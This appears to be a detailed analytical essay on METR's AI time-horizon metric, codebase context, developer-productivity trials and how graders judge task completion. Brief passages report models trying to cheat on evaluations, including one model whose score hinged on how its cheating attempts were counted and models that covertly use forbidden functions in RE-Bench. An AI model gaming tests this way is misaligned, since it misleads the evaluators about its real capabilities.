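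The time a person needs measures human effort, but the time horizon is based on using it as a proxy for how hard a task is for AI. Kwa and colleagues tested this connection on an HCAST task that involves finding a particular fact in a collection of files. They replaced the folder and file names with meaningless ones and no longer told the worker which report to look in. The average human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, so by METR's measure the task had more than doubled in size. Yet the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned the "AR report", and o1 often searched for exactly those words, found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely. The test covered only one task and one model, but it shows that a change can make a task take longer for people and still make it easier for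 AI.

Across the whole suite the connection is much stronger, with the logarithm of human time explaining about 80% of the variation in tasks' average success rates across models. Some of the remaining variation comes from task properties that affect many models alike, because when one model did worse on a task than its length predicted, others tended to as well.

The connection also depends on the kind of work. The January note reports that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because models process images poorly. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success. The price should roughly follow the hours an engineer needs, and the note's author says he still cannot explain the result.

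### The trend and its revisions

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's 50% horizon against its release date. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). They trust this rate more than any single horizon because unusually easy tasks in the suite would make every model's horizon too long but would hardly change the doubling time.

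The doubling rate also affects forecasts more than the absolute length of the horizons does. In their example, going from a horizon of 39 minutes to one working month (167 hours) takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days each. If the true horizons were all half as long as measured, the forecast date would be only 0.6 years later. If each doubling took twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later.

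METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced the original suite in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53:

| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

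METR did not retest the oldest models and reused their earlier figures, so the agreement in the fourth row is not independent confirmation. The more recent trend became steeper because the estimates for its older models fell and those for its newer models rose. The estimate for the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly from the old ones in their range of difficulty. If so, changing the tasks was enough to make AI progress since 2023 look about a fifth faster.

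In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Its software had penalized steep slopes, which made all the curves slightly too flat and the 50% horizons of recent models up to 20% too long. The corrected 50% horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, was about 12 hours.

In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, whose time horizon was "at least 16 hours", as Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026). Since then, METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite.

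METR has since put less weight on a single figure. In June, METR (2026) began measuring GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5's likely effect on AI research using five tasks, including a low-budget version of a competition to train a small language model quickly.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the latest round of evaluations on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker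 at tasks that call for judgment than at coding.

### The ceiling

To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually completes. No task in the Time Horizon 1.1 suite is longer than 30 hours. METR already called the suite nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

When a model succeeds on some of the longest tasks, there is little evidence to set an upper bound on its time horizon. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate, which he remembered as 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20.

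The evidence for human times is also weakest for the long tasks. METR has measured times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The suite contains five RE-Bench tasks, which all count as eight hours because of their time limit. If these are the five with measured times, METR has not timed anyone from start to finish on any of these long tasks.

Errors in the estimates for these tasks may not cancel out. Even if researchers guess too high as often as too low, the tasks with the longest estimates will include more than their share of high guesses, because a high guess moves a task up the list. METR therefore thinks most of its longest tasks are probably shorter than it estimates, which would mean its horizons for the best models are too long. Leaving out failed baselines has the opposite effect, but only on tasks that people have attempted.

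Measuring longer tasks would be expensive. METR pays baseliners at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to take part. Most projects that last for months involve several people, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained. According to the January note, it isn't clear what a three-year horizon would mean, because an AI system might match a person who gets regular feedback from a manager but still be unable to do the whole job alone.

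### Criticisms of the tasks and the fit

Before the suite reached its ceiling, critics had already complained that it had too few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. METR had also published the topics of the tasks, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to.

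METR has largely accepted the first point. In a reply to another critical post, *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the paper's authors explained that they had made about the minimum number of tasks needed for acceptable error bars. The January note adds that creating tasks and timing people were very expensive, and that the small number of tasks is becoming a problem.

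On the second point, METR compared results on all tasks with results on only the unpublished ones. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. Nearly all of the difference came from the RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these, while its predecessor had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is just good at this kind of optimisation problem. The comparison addresses only part of the criticism, because a company could also train on the topics of the unpublished tasks.

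Another complaint is that the measure doesn't distinguish well between models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* observes that the confidence intervals of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable. METR responds that overlapping intervals exaggerate the uncertainty about the difference, because the models attempt the same tasks and an easy set of tasks raises both results. The January note nevertheless says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

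The choice of curve matters most for the strongest models. METR's March post tried several alternatives on Opus 4.6:

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected curve | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 hours |
| Adjusting for random error in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Using unpublished tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Using unpublished tasks and adjusting for error | 5 hours 20 minutes |

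In the second row, crediting Opus 4.6 with more successes lowers its 50% horizon. The model occasionally fails very short tasks, where the logistic curve allows for almost no failures. The curve can fit these failures only by becoming flatter, and a flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper, so the 50% horizon falls, while the 80% horizon almost doubles, from a little over an hour to over two hours. Before the change, the 80% horizon was about a tenth of the 50% horizon. Some of that gap probably comes from the shape of the curve and not from unreliability on tasks of medium length.

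All the alternatives in the table give lower figures than METR's own, and METR reports that most reasonable changes it tried also lowered the figure. These figures are still within METR's confidence interval, but anyone who quotes "12 hours" without the interval is choosing a number from the upper part of the range of plausible estimates.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* criticises both the trend line and the 80% horizons. In a reply, a statistician who does some work with METR agreed with the post's "marginal" approach to the 80% horizon, which he had also used in his own model. This approach allows for differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length. The January note describes the 80% figure as something of an afterthought. As for the trend line, Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. They concede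 that a curve that will later level off also looks exponential at first, so the data cannot show whether or when growth will slow.

Other critics doubt that the horizon is closely related to ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of research tasks that AI can do in practice. METR itself warns on its page that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's normal work, because the baseliners are new to each task and the tasks are cleaner than real ones. This is a fair defence of the measurement, but it leaves open how to convert a horizon into an amount of real work.

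### Estimates in place of timings

Nobody will ever time a person on most tasks outside METR's suite, so anyone who wants human times for those tasks has to rely on estimates. Recorded times are also inexact. METR calculates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's "true" length, meaning the typical time over many people, and that 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. An estimate by someone who knows the task well is thus only slightly worse than timing one person. Timing several people is more accurate. METR's figures imply that if three people were timed, their average would fall within a factor of about 1.8 of the true length 80% of the time.

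METR could check its estimates only on tasks that people had also completed. This excludes the tasks that nobody has managed to time, which are mostly the long ones. A colleague of the January note's author, Tom Cunningham, raised the possibility that METR systematically misestimates their length, in which case it could also be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

The annotators' time bands in SWE-bench Verified are an example of such an error. Kwa and colleagues converted each band into a single estimate and compared it with the average of METR's few recorded times. For the band of 1 to 4 hours, the estimate was 120 minutes and the recorded average was 132. For the band under 15 minutes, the estimate was 3.9 minutes and the recorded average was 33. Part of this eightfold gap comes from the conversion, which treats the band as running from 1 to 15 minutes and takes the geometric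 mean. The annotators were also estimating for an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the codebase, which the people METR timed had not done.

An error of this kind distorts the trend as well as the individual figures. Based on the annotators' times for SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of about 50 seconds, compared with more than 6 minutes on METR's own tasks. The stronger o1 had much closer horizons, at 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 39 minutes on METR's tasks. Because the weaker models looked far worse than they should have, progress looked faster. For models from 2024, the doubling time was about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified and 143 days on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues consider the annotators' underestimates a likely cause of the difference.

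Language models can produce estimates with far less effort, from a ticket (a written request in a project's task list) or from the transcript of a conversation. In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Anthropic tested this on 1,000 software tickets for which developers had recorded an estimate in advance and the time they then spent. The developers' estimates had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the actual times, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.44, although it was given only the title and description of each ticket.

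These correlations are modest. If the times follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale, the developers' correlation of 0.50 means they would pick the longer of two random tickets about 67% of the time. Claude's 0.44 means it would do so about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude did almost as well as the developers, but neither could say with much confidence which of two tasks would take longer. A rank correlation also ignores errors of scale, so Claude's score would have been the same if it had tripled every estimate. Anthropic found that differently worded prompts produced very similar estimates, but this shows only that Claude is consistent, not that its estimates are accurate.

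Estimates from transcripts are harder to check than estimates from tickets, because the user did the task with AI and there is no record of how long it would have taken without it. A transcript also includes the AI's answers, and if the estimating model gives higher time estimates for longer answers, its estimates will have the same weakness as line counts.

Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 used such estimates to calculate something like a time horizon from real use. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the attempt had succeeded. Among business customers who connect their own software to Claude, the success rate fell to 50% for tasks of about 3.5 hours. For the Claude.ai app, Anthropic had to extrapolate and got about 19 hours. These figures measure something different from METR's tests, because users of the app can correct Claude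 as they go and choose tasks they expect it to manage.

Random error in Claude's time estimates probably lengthens both figures. It causes some short tasks to be counted as long and some long tasks as short, so the success rate appears to fall more slowly with task length than it does. When most attempts succeed, a slower decline means that the success rate reaches 50% at a longer task length.

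## How much does knowing the codebase change a task's size?

METR's baseliners were skilled but had never seen the projects they worked on. To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors issues (bugs to fix and changes to make) from one of METR's own repositories. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers did.

### Maintainers and contractors

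The comparison used six tasks from five recent issues, one of which contained two unrelated jobs. The tasks were part of the staff's real work, and the models couldn't have seen the solutions in training. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) attempted each task between 5 and 12 times. Maintainers graded every solution by hand as if reviewing a pull request. A score of 1 meant the solution was ready to merge, 0.75 that it was mergeable with small blemishes, 0.25 that it needed changes first, and 0 that it needed a fundamental redesign.

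| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Ratio | Contractor's score | Best model's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1: a charting step stops with an error | 5 min | 81 min | 16.2 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Issue 8: a correction to a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Issue 9, first job | 235 min | – | – | – | 0 |
| Issue 9, second job | 5 min | 69 min (slightly different version) | 13.8 | 1 | 1 |
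| Issue 10 | 20 min | – | – | – | 0 |
| Issue 11: comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 0.75 | 0.02 |

Only four tasks have both a maintainer's time and a contractor's time, and the ratios are rough. The maintainers' times look rounded to the nearest five minutes, and if a task recorded as five minutes took three, its ratio would be two-thirds higher. The lowest ratio is probably too low, because that contractor's solution still needed changes after 113 minutes.

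Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. A maintainer fixing a bug may guess the cause from similar past bugs, and may know which file to open and whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. The contractors often lacked more basic knowledge, such as what DVC was (a tool the project used to manage its data).

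The ratio may shrink as tasks get longer. The three tasks that took maintainers 5 minutes took contractors 81 minutes on average, while the 20-minute task took them 113. So a task that took a maintainer 15 minutes longer took a contractor only about 32 minutes longer. Four tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but we would expect this if contractors spend most of their time learning the project, which they only have to do once. The SWE-bench Verified estimates, which assumed an engineer who knew the code, also fit this explanation, because they were much too low for newcomers on the shortest tasks but not on the longer ones that METR timed. A maintainer's week of work would therefore not necessarily take a contractor 18 weeks.

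### Converting a horizon into a maintainer's time

The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but much worse than the maintainers' times would. Issue 11 took a maintainer five minutes, but the models almost never scored above zero on it in about 30 attempts.

This matters for anyone who uses a time horizon to predict how much work AI will take over. An issue that takes a maintainer 30 minutes would take a contractor between two and a half and nine hours at the observed ratios. Conversely, if a model's success depends on contractor time, its horizon corresponds to a much shorter stretch of a maintainer's work:

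| 50% horizon in contractor time | Maintainer's time if contractors take 5 times as long | Maintainer's time if contractors take 18 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 24 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 4 hours | 48 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 12 hours | 2 hours 24 minutes | 40 minutes |

So a model with a 12-hour horizon might complete half of the issues that a maintainer could finish in an hour or two. These conversions are illustrative, and the ratio for long tasks could be below five. They apply to work on a familiar codebase, not to METR's own test tasks, which need little context. Kwa and colleagues also think the baseliners are probably better than the average software engineer, which would have the opposite effect of making tasks look shorter.

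*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, a blog post, argues that a time horizon based on newcomers' completion times is the wrong measure for predicting when AI will automate programming jobs. Most software work requires a lot of context, so the post calls for tasks that need context and baseliners who have it. Such tasks would better test whether AI can replace an employee, but the test would be hard to build because few people know any given codebase well, and METR would need to find some for every project in the suite. Newcomers are a reasonable standard for the narrower question of which model is more capable, because they start with about as much information as the model.

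Knowing the codebase also affects whether a model is worth using. In Kwa and colleagues' study, grading a solution took maintainers 3.5 minutes on average and contractors 8 minutes. Suppose someone lets the model try first, checks the result, and does the job by hand if the model has failed. This saves time only if the model's chance of success exceeds the checking time divided by the time the job would take by hand. For a maintainer with a five-minute job, the model has to succeed more than 70% of the time (3.5 ÷ 5). A contractor who would need 81 minutes saves time if it succeeds more than 10% of the time (8 ÷ 81). A model that succeeds half the time would therefore slow the maintainer down but save the contractor more than half an hour. The contractor would be a less reliable checker, though, because maintainers' grades agreed with each other much more closely than contractors' did.

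### The 2025 trial

METR also tested whether AI helps people who know their code well. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and had each made about 1,500 commits. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

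Each developer listed real tasks from the project, splitting any that would take more than two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers reported their own working time, including any changes that reviewers asked for, and usually recorded their screens. Because they had defined the tasks before the coin flip, AI couldn't raise their apparent output by making the code longer or leading them to split the work into more tasks.

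The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Allowing AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. This is an uplift of about 0.84 (1 ÷ 1.19), meaning developers worked at about 84% of their speed without AI. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI group had by chance received slightly longer tasks, and the 19% figure corrects for this using the developers' forecasts.

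Almost everybody had expected the opposite:

| Source | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecasts | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimates afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Forecasts by 34 economists | 39% shorter |
| Forecasts by 54 machine learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it. But they were wrong about the effect of AI, and even after weeks of using it they hadn't noticed that it was slowing them down. This is a reason to be cautious about self-reported uplift from staff at AI companies.

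Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with their projects. For roughly the second half of the tasks, developers rated beforehand their experience with that type of task and how much they would need to look up. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well and on tasks where they needed to look up little. The developers' comments were consistent with this. One developer, using a feature of Git for the first time, thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Another said there was no way AI could outperform the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised part of the code.

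The AI's lack of unwritten knowledge about the codebase was another likely cause. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor who edits the wrong places. Another explained that one odd-looking line had to stay to support older versions, which the model couldn't infer without information about the data the code would have to process.

Becker and colleagues call the evidence on familiarity moderate and warn that the trial was too small to test so many causes separately. The ratings were also about types of task, which someone can know well without knowing the codebase. All 16 developers knew their projects well, so the trial had no newcomers to compare them with, and all the projects were large and old. Earlier experiments with small, artificial tasks found speedups of 21% and 56%, but they differed from this trial in many ways besides familiarity.

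The result applies to the AI tools used from February to June 2025. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of AI suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. A more reliable tool would waste less of their time, however well they knew the code.

### The 2026 follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. The 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase, and by 4% for the new developers, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

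METR does not trust these figures, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to give up AI.

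Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, eight of them take nine hours each and the other two take one hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If she keeps the two tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, METR would measure a saving of only 10%.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and found some support for this explanation. The estimated speedup was 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers mostly withheld tasks of that kind, the trial would underestimate the speedup.

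The tasks that remained also had problems. Some developers didn't finish all the tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more now than it did in early 2025, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes the stronger statement that the new data suggest "material acceleration".

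The follow-up doesn't settle the question of familiarity either. The new developers had a lower estimated speedup, even though many of them worked on smaller and less mature projects, where Becker and colleagues had thought AI might help more. But the new developers were also working on their own projects, and the selection problem could easily explain a difference of this size.

METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and trials in which each developer uses AI for every task or for none. The second design would stop developers from choosing which tasks to do without AI, but even fewer people might agree to take part. METR could also give everyone the same tasks. This would prevent developers from selecting tasks, but hardly any participants would know the code, so METR would be measuring how much AI helps newcomers.

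### How long newcomers take to catch up

In *Developer Fluency* (2010), Minghui Zhou and Audris Mockus studied how developers' productivity changes with time on a project. The number of tasks a developer completed per month levelled off within a few months on small and medium-sized projects, and within a year on large ones. Once Zhou and Mockus adjusted for task difficulty, productivity kept rising throughout the three years they studied. Developers also moved on to tasks that mattered more to customers and to the rest of the system. A plain count of completed tasks would therefore miss much of what developers gain from knowing a project.

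Learning a project also takes up other people's time. Susan Sim and Richard Holt interviewed four newcomers for *The Ramp-Up Problem in Software Projects* (1998) and concluded that mentoring was an effective but inefficient way to teach them. If a newcomer needs three hours for a task and spends one of them asking a colleague questions, the task takes four hours of human effort. METR's contractors had no such colleague, which may be one reason they took so long.

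These studies suggest that "low-context" covers a wide range. METR's contractors had known the code for less than two hours when they finished their issues. The SWE-bench annotators imagined an engineer who had spent a few hours with the codebase, and a new employee may have had weeks. The same issue could be a different size for each of them, and the ratio of 5 to 18 applies only to someone's first day with the code.

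### What the model knows about the project

An AI agent starting a new session usually has no information about the project beyond what someone has written down or what it can find by searching. Developers therefore often add instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that agents read automatically. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes these files as a long-term memory that saves developers from repeating the same explanations. They typically cover how the code is organised, how to run the tests and which conventions to follow. Agents differ in how they load the files. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven agents' source code, some load additional files only when the agent opens a folder to which they apply.

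If context matters as much for models as for people, these files should raise success rates. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested this with four combinations of agent and model on 300 SWE-bench tasks and 138 new tasks. The new tasks came from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written instruction files.

Files written by the developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance. Files written by AI lowered it by 0.5% on SWE-bench and 2% on the new tasks, and raised costs by 20% and 23% respectively. The agents followed the instructions. For example, they used one installation tool 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But overviews of the codebase didn't help them reach the relevant files in fewer steps.

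This is good evidence that such files do little to improve success on well-described tasks, but weaker evidence that context doesn't matter. Many of the original requests were too vague to test, so Gloaguen and colleagues had an AI model use the actual solution to rewrite them with a precise description of the expected behaviour. The rewritten tasks already contained much of the information that a maintainer would use to interpret a vague request. All the projects also used Python, and the models can already use its common tools well.

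In a smaller experiment, Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on up to 17 tasks from three projects. Each agent worked without any instructions, with the whole instruction file, or with a set of documents it could consult when needed:

| Agent | No instructions | Whole file | Documents on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53% | 56% | 56% |
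| Codex | 59% | 57% | 53% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. With so few tasks, the experiment would have detected even a 30-point difference only 57% of the time, so we can conclude little from the percentages alone. Khatri's inspection of the near misses is more informative. The agents had usually made a mistake in the design or details of the code that no fact in the instruction file would have prevented.

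The instruction files may reduce effort more than they improve success rates. One of Khatri's three projects had a test suite that took more than 20 minutes, and its instruction file included a warning about this. With the file, Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the average attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. This result comes from only five tasks, and Codex showed no such effect, but it resembles METR's comparison, where most of the contractors also produced an acceptable solution eventually. An evaluation that records only passes and failures would miss this benefit.

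Khatri also found that the two agents often struggled with different tasks. On six of the 15 tasks that both attempted, exactly one agent had mixed results. So a task's difficulty also depends on which AI system is doing it.

### The user's knowledge

In ordinary use, a person can supply context that the model lacks. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude read the transcripts, rated each user's expertise at the task from novice to expert, and judged whether the session had succeeded. A success counted as "verified" only if there was hard evidence, such as passing tests.

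Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, while users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, 4% of novices and 15% of experts still reached verified success. These comparisons are between sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject and month, by users in the same broad occupation group. Having a software job mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else did so 29% of the time.

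The ratings of expertise and success both come from the same transcript, so they are not independent. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A user may look less expert simply because the session went badly. Expertise here means knowing the subject of the task, which may not include knowing the codebase.

Experts succeeded more often with AI in Anthropic's study, while developers in METR's trial lost more time with it on tasks they knew well. Both can be true because Anthropic measured how often people succeed with AI, and METR compared their speed with and without it. An expert can give better instructions and catch more mistakes, and still take longer than she would have alone. A novice may fail more often and still gain more from the tool.

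### Can models acquire context quickly?

One could reply that the maintainer's advantage is temporary, because a model can read a codebase much faster than a person and might compress a newcomer's first month into minutes. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as a milestone partly because new employees start to produce value around then, so an AI system that could complete a month-long task might also be able to learn a project as they do.

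The reply is plausible for anything written in the code. In METR's comparison, the contractors had to look up the tools, but the models did not. In the 2025 trial, one maintainer learned of a function in his own project from an AI tool. On small issues, contractors seem to spend most of their time learning such things, and a model could skip much of that learning.

The argument is less convincing for knowledge that isn't in the code, such as which customers still depend on an old feature, or why the team rejected an obvious solution two years ago. Some of this may be in old discussions, which a model can read if someone gives it access. Some was never written down, so the model has to ask, as a new employee would. It also has to recognise that information is missing. Kwa and colleagues observed that the models of the time tended to start a task as if they already had the information they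 needed, and looked for more only after failing.

Those models date from 2024, and later ones are far more capable, so their failure on issue 11 is little evidence of what AI can do today. The instruction-file experiments used newer models, but their task descriptions already contained much of the context. A better test would give current models the original, vague requests, both with and without the project's past discussions, and compare their results with those of people who had known the code for a day, a month and a year.

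### What a task record should state

A task's human time means little without a description of the person. METR's issue 8 consisted of a title and one sentence, noting that a statistical procedure did not reweight the test runs. Its record could look like this:

| | Maintainer | Contractor | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation to the project | Regular maintainer | Outsider | No special training on it |
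| Instructions | Title and one sentence | The same | The same |
| Time includes learning the project | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Time | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | Not reported |
| Score | 1 | 0.25 | 0 in all 15 attempts |

This would look like a two-hour task from the contractor's column alone and a 20-minute task from the maintainer's. For other tasks, the record should also include the person's months on the project, their experience with similar tasks, and whether they could ask a colleague. For an AI system, it should list the instruction files, past discussions and notes from earlier sessions that the system could read. If a person supervised the AI, the record should include how well that person knew the codebase and how long they spent explaining the task and checking the result.

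## What does a completed task show?

A task record also needs to include who or what judged the task complete. The completion rate, the share of attempted tasks that a grader accepts, depends on the grader as well as the worker. So does the time horizon, because METR calculates it from passes and failures.

### How graders decide

Most coding benchmarks use tests hidden from the AI system. SWE-bench has two sets. As OpenAI explains, "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass once someone has fixed the issue, while "pass-to-pass" tests check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The system completes the task only if every test passes.

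Tasks with a numerical result, such as the speed of a program, need a threshold for success, which METR sets at a level that people reached. An attempt that falls just short counts the same as one that achieved nothing. When Kwa and colleagues gave partial credit instead, the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from about one hour to nearly two. They think partial credit makes recent models look too good, because averaging half credit is easier than matching a person half the time.

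The third kind of grader is a reviewer, who reads the change and decides whether to merge it. A reviewer can judge things that are hard to test automatically, such as readability, but reviewers disagree with one another. When METR had people score solutions to its own issues, the maintainers' scores correlated at 88–91% and the contractors' at 50–60%.

All three can make mistakes in both directions:

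| Grader | Accepts bad work if | Rejects good work if |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | The tests miss part of the request | The tests require a detail that the request never mentioned |
| Score threshold | A forbidden shortcut raises the score | The threshold is higher than the job requires |
| Reviewer | The reviewer overlooks a bug | The reviewer is stricter than the project normally is |

Both errors in the second row may occur in RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning tasks. One task forbids certain functions, but models sometimes use them indirectly in ways the automatic scoring can't detect. METR may also have set the thresholds too high, because it based them on the scores of people who were allowed to use AI tools.

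### Reviewing work that passed the tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared hidden tests with human review on 18 issues from two of the open-source projects in its 2025 productivity trial. The issues took the projects' maintainers an average of 1.3 hours. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38% (± 19 points) of its attempts, roughly the rate expected from its one-hour time horizon.

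METR staff then read 15 of the agent's pull requests and judged that none was ready to merge:

| Problem | Share of the 11 that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

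Apart from failures in the core function, the problems were about as common in pull requests that passed the tests as in those that failed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing pull request mergeable, about a third of the time the original task took. If this is right, the agent had done a good part of the job, even though a count of mergeable pull requests would be zero. METR calls the estimates very rough, and they came from its own staff, who did not maintain the projects.

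Only four of the pull requests had passed the tests, so the result is weak evidence of how often passing work is mergeable. Even if half of all passing pull requests were mergeable, a sample of four would include no mergeable ones about 6% of the time. Both projects are also large and have strict standards for documentation and testing, unlike many software projects.

METR (2026) followed this with a larger study of SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches, or proposed code changes, for 95 issues. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and most had passed the hidden tests. METR did not tell the reviewers which patches were AI-written. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, and this instruction favored the AI patches.

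The reviewers also received 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had merged years before, and they accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore treated 68% as the highest rate one could expect and divided the models' acceptance rates by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the test pass rate (35 points without the adjustment). METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so METR can't tell whether these differences come from the projects or the reviewers.

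Reviewers gave one of three main reasons for each rejection:

- The code was of poor quality, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions.
- The patch broke other code.
- The patch did not properly fix the issue.

The balance between these reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

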